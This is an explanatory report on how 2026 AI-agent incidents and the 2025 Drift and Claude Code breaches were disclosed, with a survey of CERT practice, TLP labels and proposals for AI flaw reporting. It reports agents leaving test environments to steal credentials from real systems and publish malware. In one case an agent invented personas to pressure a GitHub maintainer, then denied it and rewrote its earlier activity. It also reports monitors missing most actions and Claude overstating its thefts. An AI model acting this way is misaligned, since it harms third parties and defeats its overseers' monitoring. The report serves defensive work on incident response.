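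Accounts differ on who stopped the package and how quickly. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic defenses and says the package was available for roughly an hour. In *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, Hakan (2026) checked PyPI's logs and found that it had quarantined the package within 18 minutes. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert in Vienna who spotted the malware and warned about it. These accounts may be compatible if the expert's report set off an automatic quarantine and Anthropic counted the time until the package was deleted.

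The quarantine prevented new downloads but didn't protect machines that had already run the code. According to OSV, the package copied any passwords and access keys it found in a machine's settings, then tried to get into any databases it could reach. Someone had to tell the machines' owners to replace those keys.

Anthropic was better placed than PyPI to trace the systems' owners. PyPI's public statistics show 19 downloads with the standard installation tool that day, but they do not identify the downloaders. The package had sent each machine's name, settings and network details to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Anthropic evidently had enough of this data to count 15 systems. Anthropic's model had also taken the keys. Anthropic therefore had the duty to trace the owners, with help from PyPI where the stolen data did not identify them.

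Anthropic told the PyPI team about the incident and gave it the relevant indicators of compromise. The July post does not mention any notice to the owners of the other 14 systems. They may be among the "affected parties" in the September report, but Anthropic does not say so. Some of the 14 were probably also scanners, whose owners expect them to run malware. Those scanners could still have exposed sensitive data, since the security company's scanner was also built to run malware and gave away working credentials.

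Anthropic could have reached all the owners at once by publishing the package's name on July 30, since anyone could then have searched their own installation records for it in a few minutes. Anthropic left the name out, perhaps out of the same caution that led it to hold back most of its transcripts to protect the organizations affected. But the name had already been in a public malware database for 12 days without exposing anybody. Hakan recounts that an outsider worked out the name with the help of AI and posted it in a chat group on September 6. A line naming Anthropic's agent was added to OSV's entry on September 9, 41 days after Anthropic's first post.

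Leaving out the victims' names also made work for uninvolved companies. The day after the disclosure, the security vendor StepSecurity told its readers that it was not the company with the scanner. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) adds that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Other package-scanning firms presumably faced the same question from their customers.

### Disclosures in early August

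The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident while Anthropic was sending its notices. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

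In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that a bystander also flagged the code as malicious, and that the agent denied it and rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless.

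In this case outsiders noticed the attack while it was happening, but the one who raised the alarm alerted the attacker. Nothing about the fake accounts pointed to AISI, a British government laboratory, which found out through its own network monitoring. A report to GitHub might have got the accounts closed, but GitHub could not easily have traced them to AISI either, because the agent was using Tor.

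AISI handled the notices well once it knew. Before publishing, it told GitHub, and the two worked together to notify the users the agent had dealt with and remove what it had left behind. The clean-up mattered because one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents had found and used them. AISI says it also contacted the other affected parties, but gives no dates. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

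OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on the same day as AISI. In one, a model had broken into a real website, according to Constantin. It is unclear when the website's owner heard about it, or from whom. Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot also made disclosures in this period, but it is unclear whether either had warned anyone privately first.

### Public disclosure as a warning between labs

OpenAI's post of July 21 was arguably the most effective warning of the summer. Anthropic, which credits the post with prompting its review, started searching within two days and had found three victims within three days. OpenAI did not need a contact at Anthropic, a confidentiality agreement or any idea that Anthropic had a problem. The post also gave other labs something specific to look for, internet access from tests that should not have had any. Anthropic in turn urged other labs to search their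 own records.

But it came too late for everyone Anthropic's models had already attacked. People at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in a test on May 26, 53 days before Mythos 5 uploaded its package. If OpenAI had told other labs then, Anthropic might have checked its own tests and found Irregular's open connection. That would have been too late to stop the January and April break-ins, but it might have prevented the one in July. OpenAI would have had little reason to announce an odd test result publicly in May, but it could have sent a short private message to the few companies running similar tests.

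AISI's case is a more direct test because its agents began misbehaving on July 25, four days after OpenAI's post. The post evidently did not lead AISI to close its tests off from the internet. One likely reason is that OpenAI had described models escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider that choice as models improved.

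By Friday, July 24, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards in a hacking test, had attacked real companies. The next day Mythos 5 began doing much the same at AISI, again without those safeguards. A message that Friday evening to everyone testing the model without safeguards would have given AISI a strong reason to pause. Neither the July 30 post nor the August one mentions such a message. Anthropic disclosed its findings publicly two days after AISI had stopped its tests.

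The company also has to be willing to publish. OpenAI published after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and gone to the police. Anthropic was under less pressure, because the organizations it reached had noticed nothing and the malware entry listed no culprit. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing when it could have corrected the network settings and kept quiet, but the next company may decide not to publish.

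Labs that rely on public posts also get the publisher's view of its own failure. In July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. In September it withdrew much of this. It had been too ready to believe the models' statements that everything was simulated, and it now found that their reasoning had been biased toward continuing. A lab that read only the July post would have checked its network settings. After September it would also have tested its monitors, because one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not. Anthropic explains the early error by its wish to disclose quickly. That was the right priority for the victims, who could change their passwords without knowing why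 the model had acted as it did.

Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that some commentators suspected the disclosures were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. A security team at another lab is less likely to react that way to a direct message with technical details it can check.

Anthropic has since asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to seal the test environment, check that the task can be solved, state what is off limits, and monitor each run as it happens. If a model leaves the permitted area, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Anthropic's published list of these practices does not specify whether that person should then call Anthropic, the owner of the system the model has reached, or the other organizations testing the same model that day.

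## Compromised and misused AI services already in use

Labs could stop the agents of summer 2026 by ending a test, but a vendor that shuts down a product companies use every day cuts off every customer and still has to find out which ones are in danger. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from a sales chatbot, and its vendor had to warn the companies that had installed it. A month later, Anthropic discovered that some of its customers were spies and had to warn the organizations they were attacking.

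### Drift: a warning that grew for two weeks

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its vendor, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other software, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records and support tickets. For each connection, Drift holds an access token that lets it in without anyone logging on. Between August 8 and August 18, 2025, thieves used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Salesforce spoke of only "a small number of customers", according to BeyondMachines.

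The thieves presented the Drift chatbot's tokens directly to Salesforce without having to trick the chatbot, so whoever supplied Drift's language model would have seen nothing odd in the model's traffic. To Salesforce's systems, the connections appeared to come from a known program with a valid token. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, however, Drift's own traffic comes only from a fixed list of network addresses, and a valid Drift token used from anywhere else is suspect. The thieves connected from other addresses, so an automatic check might have caught the theft on its first day.

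Salesloft says the intrusion began on March 22. The intruder got into the company's GitHub account, copied code, and later reached the AWS systems where Drift kept its tokens. The first public notice came nearly five months after the intrusion began, on August 20, and each notice after that covered more.

| Date (2025) | Who told whom | What they said was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft, on its website | A security issue in Drift, whose links to Salesforce it had cut |
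| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft, to Cloudflare | Cloudflare's Salesforce data, and that of other Drift customers |
| August 26 | Google and Salesloft, to the public | Data of customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce |
| August 28 | Google, to the public and to affected email administrators | Every token stored in or connected to Drift, and some email accounts |
| September 2 | Cloudflare, to its own customers | Anything they had written in a support ticket |
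| After September 6 | Salesloft, to all Drift customers | All Drift integrations and related data |

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that linked Salesloft's Drift to Salesforce, which locked the thieves out of every customer's Salesforce account at once. This was the most effective step taken that day, and it did not depend on anyone reading a warning. Salesloft's notice was less effective. As summarized in PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*, Salesloft wrote that it had detected a security issue in Drift and revoked the connections. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, did not know that its own data might be affected until the two vendors contacted it three days later.

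Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) relayed Salesloft's assurance that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* on August 26, but withdrew it two days later. The thieves also had tokens for Drift Email, which they had used on August 9 to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. The assurance was therefore wrong for companies that used Drift only for email. Google revoked the email tokens and notified the administrators of the affected accounts.

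Drift stored tokens for many kinds of software, so it would have been safer to assume from the start that someone who had one kind had them all. Hundreds of companies would then have had to replace credentials, possibly for nothing. But a first notice can at least list what the investigators haven't ruled out. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, made the cautious assumption on its own and checked, though it had received no notice that it was affected. Its Salesforce data was untouched, but one email account had been exposed to the thieves through Drift Email.

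Salesforce also chose caution. Its *Security Advisories* record that on August 28 it disconnected every Salesloft product, not just Drift. Salesloft's customers could not sync their sales records for more than a week. Mandiant, which Salesloft had hired, later found only limited reconnaissance around the main Salesloft product, but Salesforce did not know that when it had to decide.

Neither vendor could cancel the keys that some customers managed themselves to link Drift to other programs. Those customers had to cancel the keys in the other programs, so they depended entirely on reading the warning. Salesloft also made its own messages harder to trust. While rebuilding Drift in September, it told customers to disregard automated notifications that Drift might send during weekend security tests. Anyone who did so would also have ignored a real alert sent through Drift that weekend.

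By September 6, Salesloft had explained how the intruder got from GitHub to the tokens, but CyberScoop noted that it still had not said how the intruder got into the GitHub account. A customer deciding whether to reconnect Drift would want to know, since the same way in might still be open.

### From Cloudflare to Cloudflare's customers

Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of what the thieves did in its Salesforce account. They logged in late on August 12 and spent several days counting records and studying how the support team worked. On August 17 they copied the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the theft. The vendors' message arrived six days later, too late to prevent the theft. But the thieves probably wanted passwords to use in further attacks, which might still be preventable.

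Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support tickets. Cloudflare searched the stolen ticket text, found 104 access tokens for its own services, and replaced each one immediately. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare could replace these tokens on its own because it had issued them. Only the customers could change their passwords for other companies' services, and Cloudflare notified them on September 2, 16 days after the theft and ten days after it had learned of the theft.

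Cloudflare spent those ten days investigating and working out which customers to notify. It knew early that the tickets might contain passwords. A short notice in the first week, telling customers to change any credentials they had pasted into a ticket, would probably have served them better than a complete one on September 2. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of the affected companies also analyzed the stolen data before notifying customers, and leaves open whether they were fast enough.

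The one faint early sign came on August 9, three days before the break-in, when someone using an address that later turned up in the theft tested a Cloudflare customer's token and found that it didn't work. Cloudflare suspects the token may have come from another Drift customer the thieves had already robbed. One company can learn little from a single failed login, but several companies comparing their failed logins that week might have spotted the pattern.

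### Claude Code: spies among a lab's customers

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and it can run commands on its user's computer. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using it to break into other organizations. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that November. According to SecureWorld's summary, *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

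Anthropic could see the campaign directly because the attackers' instructions and Claude's replies both passed through its systems. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing authorized testing for a security firm, and had split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. But together the requests numbered in the thousands and at times came several per second, which is faster than any human tester works.

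However, the logs were an unreliable record of the damage. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, but Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. A lab that warns a victim based on its agent's own account may therefore lead the victim to investigate a theft that never happened.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company also notified affected organizations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. The public learned of the operation about two months after its discovery. Anthropic was right to tell the targets first, but it has not published the dates of the individual notices, so it is unclear whether a target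 heard on the first day or the tenth. The timing could matter because a banned attacker knows they have been detected and may start deleting evidence before the target is notified.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic's 13-page public report contained no indicators of compromise. Readers who feared that their company was on the target list therefore had nothing to search for. Google's advisory on Drift was more useful because it listed 20 network addresses and four program signatures, which any company with Salesforce logs could search for right away.

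Anthropic may have shared such traces privately. It may also have had fewer than a victim would. A lab sees the address a customer connects from, which may differ from the address the attack reaches the target from. The attackers also relied mostly on standard hacking tools, which many defenders already look for. Even so, a few addresses with a note on how reliable they were would have been more useful than none.

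### When a cloud host sells the model

Anthropic could map this campaign because it held the logs. It would have had much less evidence if the spies had used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. In April 2026, AWS still promised Bedrock customers that it did not store prompts or responses and that no person reviewed them. AWS might share anonymized scores from its automated filters with the labs, but nothing that would identify an attacker or a target.

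The terms have changed twice since then. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Bedrock customers who wanted it had to agree to share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ reported that the model was available for three days before it was removed under the US export order. AWS has since dropped the sharing requirement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must now accept review by AWS before they can use a Fable model. AWS stores the traffic and scans it automatically, and its staff may read anything flagged. AWS still keeps no record of traffic to older Claude models, so if an attacker uses Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, there are no stored prompts for anyone to find.

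On Azure, Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI's models for abuse, while Anthropic monitors the use of Claude. Microsoft's automated tools look for signs of abuse, and authorized Microsoft employees may read flagged samples, but OpenAI cannot see the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic runs the Claude service and reviews flagged content itself, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customers' contact details and usage volume, so Anthropic knows whom to contact if an agent goes wrong. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Azure because of how the data is handled.

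Google Cloud logs all traffic to the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the labs run automated tools over the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic. For other companies' models, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default.

| Model and host | Who inspects the traffic | What reaches the lab | What zero retention removes |
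|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on AWS | AWS | No prompts or responses | The 30-day record |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | No prompts or responses | Storage and human review; automated checks may continue |
| Claude on Azure | Anthropic | Flagged content, safety scores and customer contacts | Stored content; live filters continue |
| Claude Fable and newer GPT models on Google Cloud | Google and the lab | Logged traffic, for automated analysis | The 30-day record |

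Anthropic may be able to see an attack that runs on Fable through Google, but it can't see the same attack through AWS. An attacker with an account at each would split the evidence between two hosts. Anthropic now depends on AWS to connect requests spread over many sessions and accounts there. The AWS terms keep the customer's content from Anthropic. They don't forbid AWS from telling Anthropic that an account is attacking a hospital, but they describe no procedure for doing so.

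### What zero data retention hides

Under zero data retention, neither the host nor the lab stores a customer's prompts and responses. Eligible business customers can currently have it even for the Fable models. Anthropic says its live filters still check this traffic and that it can still enforce its rules, so a filter may still catch a blatant request for help with an attack. But without a stored record, the host and the lab can't connect small requests made over several weeks, or look up the relevant requests if a victim calls afterwards with a time and an address.

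On Azure, approved customers can switch off both storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft has warned that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. Google exempts customers with a master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. Google labels one version of Gemini 4 "Cyber Permissive", presumably because it refuses less hacking work. It keeps this model's logs inside the customer's environment, but Google staff may not read them if the customer has a master agreement.

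The customers who get these exemptions are mostly established businesses, and few are likely to be spies, but thieves could still take over their agents. Drift's customers were established businesses too, and the thieves got in with valid tokens. An agent at a bank is a good target because it has valuable access, and Anthropic acknowledges that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring the traffic. If both companies have agreed to store nothing, the bank may be the only one that can notice a takeover.

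The customer-held storage that Anthropic announced in September fits that case fairly well, because its automated tools will look for signs of stolen credentials, which the customer's own staff can revoke. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026. There is a gap in the meantime, because in early November the new storage was not yet available and AWS was offering eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models until December 31.

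### Reporting a workload to its host

AWS's abuse desk forwards a victim's complaint without naming the customer. Microsoft has a Report Abuse Portal for its OpenAI service, and Google has a web form for suspected abuse of its cloud.

Of the 20 Drift addresses on Google's list, one belonged to AWS and one to DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud host. The other 18 were exit points of the Tor network, and complaints about them would have achieved nothing. The intruder at Cloudflare worked from the AWS address until August 16. If someone had complained that week, AWS could have identified and suspended the account. But on August 17 the intruder switched to the DigitalOcean address for the theft, so stopping it would have required a second complaint, answered within three minutes. Revoking the stolen token would have ended access from all 20 addresses.

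AWS would also have forwarded the complaint to the account holder, who may have been one of the thieves or, like Modal's customer in July 2026, another victim.

AI agents pose a further problem because the program may run at one host while the model runs at another. DigitalOcean, for example, could identify the customer who rented the machine but would not see prompts sent to a model on Bedrock. AWS staff who review those prompts would have no reason to know about a complaint to DigitalOcean. The victim would need DigitalOcean to find out which model the program was calling and then tell AWS or the lab.

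The hosts' published terms provide for contacting the customer when their own monitoring finds abuse. AWS emails the account holder to ask about the use and may suspend access if nobody answers. Google's staff may contact the customer for clarification. Neither company's terms mention contacting the target of an attack, such as a hospital, even if the flagged prompts contain its name and address and a list of stolen passwords. AWS names an outside recipient only for apparent child sexual abuse images, which it may report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse.

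## How computer emergency response teams pass on warnings

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, takes reports of attacks and security holes, checks them, and passes them on to whoever needs them. Victims of computer attacks have been able to turn to these teams since 1988. The teams have no customer to protect, unlike a cloud host, which also sees only its own machines. Governments, industries and large companies now run hundreds of CERTs, and several proposals for AI copy their methods.

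### The worm of 1988 and the first CERT

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program written by a Cornell graduate student began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. By the next morning it had infected thousands. The press reported a total of 6,000, though a Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. The program, later called the Morris worm, slowed machines until they were useless but destroyed no files.

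GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how people who saw the worm did not know whom to tell, so they telephoned and faxed whoever they could think of. Many sites disconnected from the network, which kept the worm out but cut them off from news of the repairs. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no specialist on site to choose between them. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* adds that one warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

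Programmers at Berkeley posted repairs by late the next day, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. The network had enough experts, but it lacked a way to get their findings to everyone else.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded the early internet, set up the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon University within two weeks. In its announcement, DARPA (1988) conceded that no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer, so it asked the team to build a network of contacts with that expertise. By March 1990 the team had more than 600 contacts and took reports at any hour, according to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the magazine of the team's host institute. The team sometimes told sites about break-ins they had not noticed, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

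A coordinator like this gives people a single place to send reports, and it can check a report before hundreds of others act on it. It also knows whom to contact at the affected organizations. The Carnegie Mellon team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), eventually had secure channels to about 800 software makers.

CERT's neutrality is harder to copy. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who led the response to the Morris worm, told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a safe place for institutions to share information they would not publish. A neutral CERT could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026 by asking OpenAI about the hostname in the evidence without revealing who wanted to know.

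Scherlis also thought that nobody would have enough trust in a single team serving everyone, and he welcomed the spread of CERTs. Since 1990 they have had an umbrella organization, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Much of a CERT's work concerns software security flaws that attackers may not have found yet. Coordinated disclosure means telling the software's maker about a flaw privately and agreeing on when to publish it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* reduces the process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when?

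Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor does not answer, disputes the finding, or is only one of many affected. The guide advises recipients to assume that someone who has taken the trouble to report a problem means well. An analyst then verifies the report and decides how urgent it is. Some reports are too vague for the analyst to reproduce the problem, and others describe problems the vendor is already fixing.

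The next step is to search for other products with the same hole. This matters because, as GAO observed, a published repair also shows intruders where to look. In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a repair for a program that transferred files between computers. Other companies had not repaired the same hole in their systems. In November and December, intruders used the hole to enter machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. Livermore had installed Berkeley's repair wherever it could, but had to wait for another vendor to repair its other machines.

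Coordinators try to have every vendor ready before anyone publishes, which takes a lot of correspondence. Ten companies writing to one another directly need 45 lines of communication, but only ten if they all go through a coordinator.

Everyone involved agrees to keep the flaw secret until publication, an arrangement called an embargo. Its length is a compromise, because complicated repairs take time, but each extra week or party makes a leak more likely, and someone else may find the same flaw independently. CERT/CC considers attackers already using the flaw a strong reason to publish sooner.

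Finally, the vendor, the coordinator or both publish an advisory. It usually includes the flaw's number in a public catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Customers still have to install the repair.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

People are more willing to send a sensitive message if they know how widely it will be shared. CERTs mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British government center devised in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST now maintains it. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and one stricter variant. The examples in the last column apply the labels to the kinds of warning that labs had to send in 2026.

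| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody | The name of a victim, given to one investigator |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | A stolen password that the recipient's staff must replace |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need to know | Evidence that a cloud host should relay to customers at risk |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers in the same community, but not publicly | Network addresses an agent has attacked from |
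| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The name of a malicious package |

A badly chosen label can delay a warning. If a lab marks its message to a hospital's night clerk TLP:RED, the clerk must reach someone at the lab and get explicit permission before showing it to the engineer who can disconnect the pharmacy system.

Unless the sender of a TLP:GREEN warning defines the community it can be shared with, recipients are to assume the community is people in cybersecurity and defense. A security engineer at a lab could reasonably doubt whether this includes the lab's researchers who test models. If the warning is about an agent's behavior, the sender should say that those researchers are included.

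### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

The software flaws behind OpenAI's July 2026 incident went through much of this routine. The package server that the agents took over ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that many companies use to store and distribute software. OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on July 6, a day after opening its investigation.

More flaws came to light because the agents had got back onto the internet by July 8 through another hole nobody had known about. OpenAI reported what it found, helped JFrog reproduce the problems, and checked that the patches worked. On July 27, JFrog announced a repaired version in a blog post, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). It had already protected the customers whose copies it runs in its own cloud. It told those who run their own copies, as OpenAI does, that they had to upgrade.

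In a July 28 post, Willison counts eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-65921* rates one of them 8.8 out of 10 for severity. On July 31 the Dutch national cybersecurity center (NCSC-NL) passed the news on to its own audience in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). A Dutch company could therefore learn that it had to upgrade without any contact with OpenAI.

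JFrog says OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. If JFrog is counting from July 5, the patches covered only the flaws known at the time, since the agents were soon using others. The public entries appeared 21 days after OpenAI's first report, which is quick for an ordinary flaw, but the agents were already using these. Their attack file for one of the flaws was in a publicly readable storage account from July 13 until at least July 19. Neither company has reported that an outsider found the file.

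When the entries appeared, neither company would confirm that the agents had used these flaws, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. To check old logs for the same kind of attack, a customer would have needed to know which flaws were involved.

On September 1, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another Artifactory flaw that attackers were reportedly exploiting. The July release did not fix it. The next day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack. Nothing published connects this flaw to OpenAI's reports, but the warning traveled along the same route.

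OpenAI had no such route for what its agents were doing. When they started their message board in May, they used passwords OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw, so there was no bug to report to JFrog and there could be no CVE number or advisory. On July 5 the responders had evidence of both a software flaw and agents working together to attack the network. JFrog heard about the flaw within a day, but in August OpenAI was still adding rules to its response plan for escalating such behavior.

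On August 5, after OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, JFrog added a note to its post to warn Artifactory's other users that agents can turn a leftover upload password into a shared memory. Any company that lets its agents use Artifactory could have taken the password away in May if it had been warned then.

### What happens when researchers warn strangers

JFrog was easy to warn because it has a security team that expects such reports. The owner of a badly configured server may never have received one. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers ran three large experiments to find out whether such owners respond to warnings.

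One test of emailed warnings followed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption program that let outsiders read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, many servers were still vulnerable. Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, emailed the contacts listed for those servers' networks. They wrote to a random half at once and to the other half, the comparison group, about a week later. The patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the group still waiting. Conditions were favorable, because Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks and a fix was ready to install.

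In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues sent warnings about less famous problems, including industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied who received the warning and how much it explained. Sending a detailed message directly to the network's listed contact worked better than going through national CERTs. Even so, most contacts did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and reminders did not help.

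Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) found in *Hey, You Have a Problem* that most warnings about vulnerable websites were lost before anyone read them. They sent 35,832 reports covering a list of more than 44,000 sites, and only 2,064 of the reports (5.8%) were read. About 40% of the owners who read a report fixed their site. After a month, nearly three quarters of the sites on the list were still open to attack.

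Owners who read a warning were thus fairly likely to act on it, but getting them to read it was hard. Reaching website owners has probably become harder since 2018, because registrars have hidden many owners' contact details to comply with European privacy law. The results may not fully apply to AI incidents, because "our agent is in your database" is more alarming than "your server is out of date" and might get a faster answer. Even so, Anthropic could not at first reach one of its three victims.

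CISA tries to warn organizations about ransomware attacks before their files are encrypted. Attackers often spend hours or days inside a network first, and security researchers and internet companies sometimes see signs of this and tell CISA. The agency works out who the victim is and has a member of its regional staff get in touch, because a call from a government employee in the same state is easier to verify than an email from a stranger. When CISA announced the program in March 2023, it said many of the first 60 or so organizations it warned had removed the intruders before any encryption or theft. It sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and 2,131 in 2024, but these totals do not show how many attacks the program stopped.

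Sometimes CISA can see a vulnerable machine but cannot tell whose it is, because it has only a network address and the internet provider will not name the customer. A law that took effect in January 2021 lets CISA subpoena the provider for the customer's identity if the machine is of a kind used in critical infrastructure, such as an industrial controller. CISA then has seven days to notify the owner, who does not have to act on the warning. The law excludes home computers and personal phones.

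CISA's power to identify equipment owners could help a lab that finds an unfamiliar address in its agent's logs. If the address belongs to a controller with a known security hole, the lab could report it to CISA, which could get the owner's name. But a hospital could not use this power to find out whose agent was attacking it, because the power is for finding the owners of vulnerable equipment, and the attacking machine may not be vulnerable.

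### Does disclosure work for AI models?

CERT/CC was considering flaws in AI models well before the current agents existed. In 2020 it published a vulnerability note warning that classifiers trained by the standard method, gradient descent, can be made to misclassify almost anything. The weakness was real, but it applied to a large part of the field and there was no update to install. In 2021 the Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CERT/CC, asked in its slides for *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reported only one known CVE entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022, for a spam filter.

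The institute set up a response team for AI security in 2023. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, says that people who find a flaw in one model often report it to that model's developer and have no reason to check whether other companies' products share it.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 authors for a shared Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send the center a standard flaw report, and the center would pass it to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public. Under the proposal, AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, because some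 terms of service forbid the probing that uncovers flaws.

No such center exists yet, but some of its functions do. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields across the 12 systems. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competiters whose models might have the same flaw. They then built a website where a person fills in one form, with six compulsory fields, and chooses which developers, agencies and incident databases receive it. CERT/CC is one of the available recipients, and its staff and the AI response team can arrange disclosure among the affected companies.

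Critics can object that this approach is borrowed from software, where a flaw stays in a particular version of one company's product until a patch removes it. A model's bad behavior may appear once in a thousand runs. It may come from training, the deployer's instructions or the agent's tools, so it may be unclear who should fix it. Retraining a model is also less straightforward than replacing a few lines of code.

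The lack of a patch is the weakest part of this objection. CERT/CC accepts other remedies when no patch is available, and an AI developer can add a filter, withdraw a tool or restrict an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) once they hear about them, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. A fix may still miss a reworded version of the same jailbreak, so a report on a model probably has to stay open longer than one on a conventional program.

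The Berkeley case shows that having many vendors is also an old problem, and it makes a coordinator more useful. Longpre and Appel want reports of intermittent behavior to state how often it occurs.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name, and a victim may not know even that. For example, the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased prototype, so no outsider could have named it. People who tested early versions of FLARE-AI complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the team added one.

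Disclosure can therefore work for a flaw that will still be there next week, but it is poorly suited to an agent that is already breaking into a hospital, because verifying the report and keeping it under embargo would give the agent more time. The better precedent for that case is the emergency service that the first CERT ran in 1990, which had a single 24-hour phone number and a list of people who could act. FLARE-AI sends its reports to developers and coordinators through their usual channels, and these recipients would still have to find the hospital.

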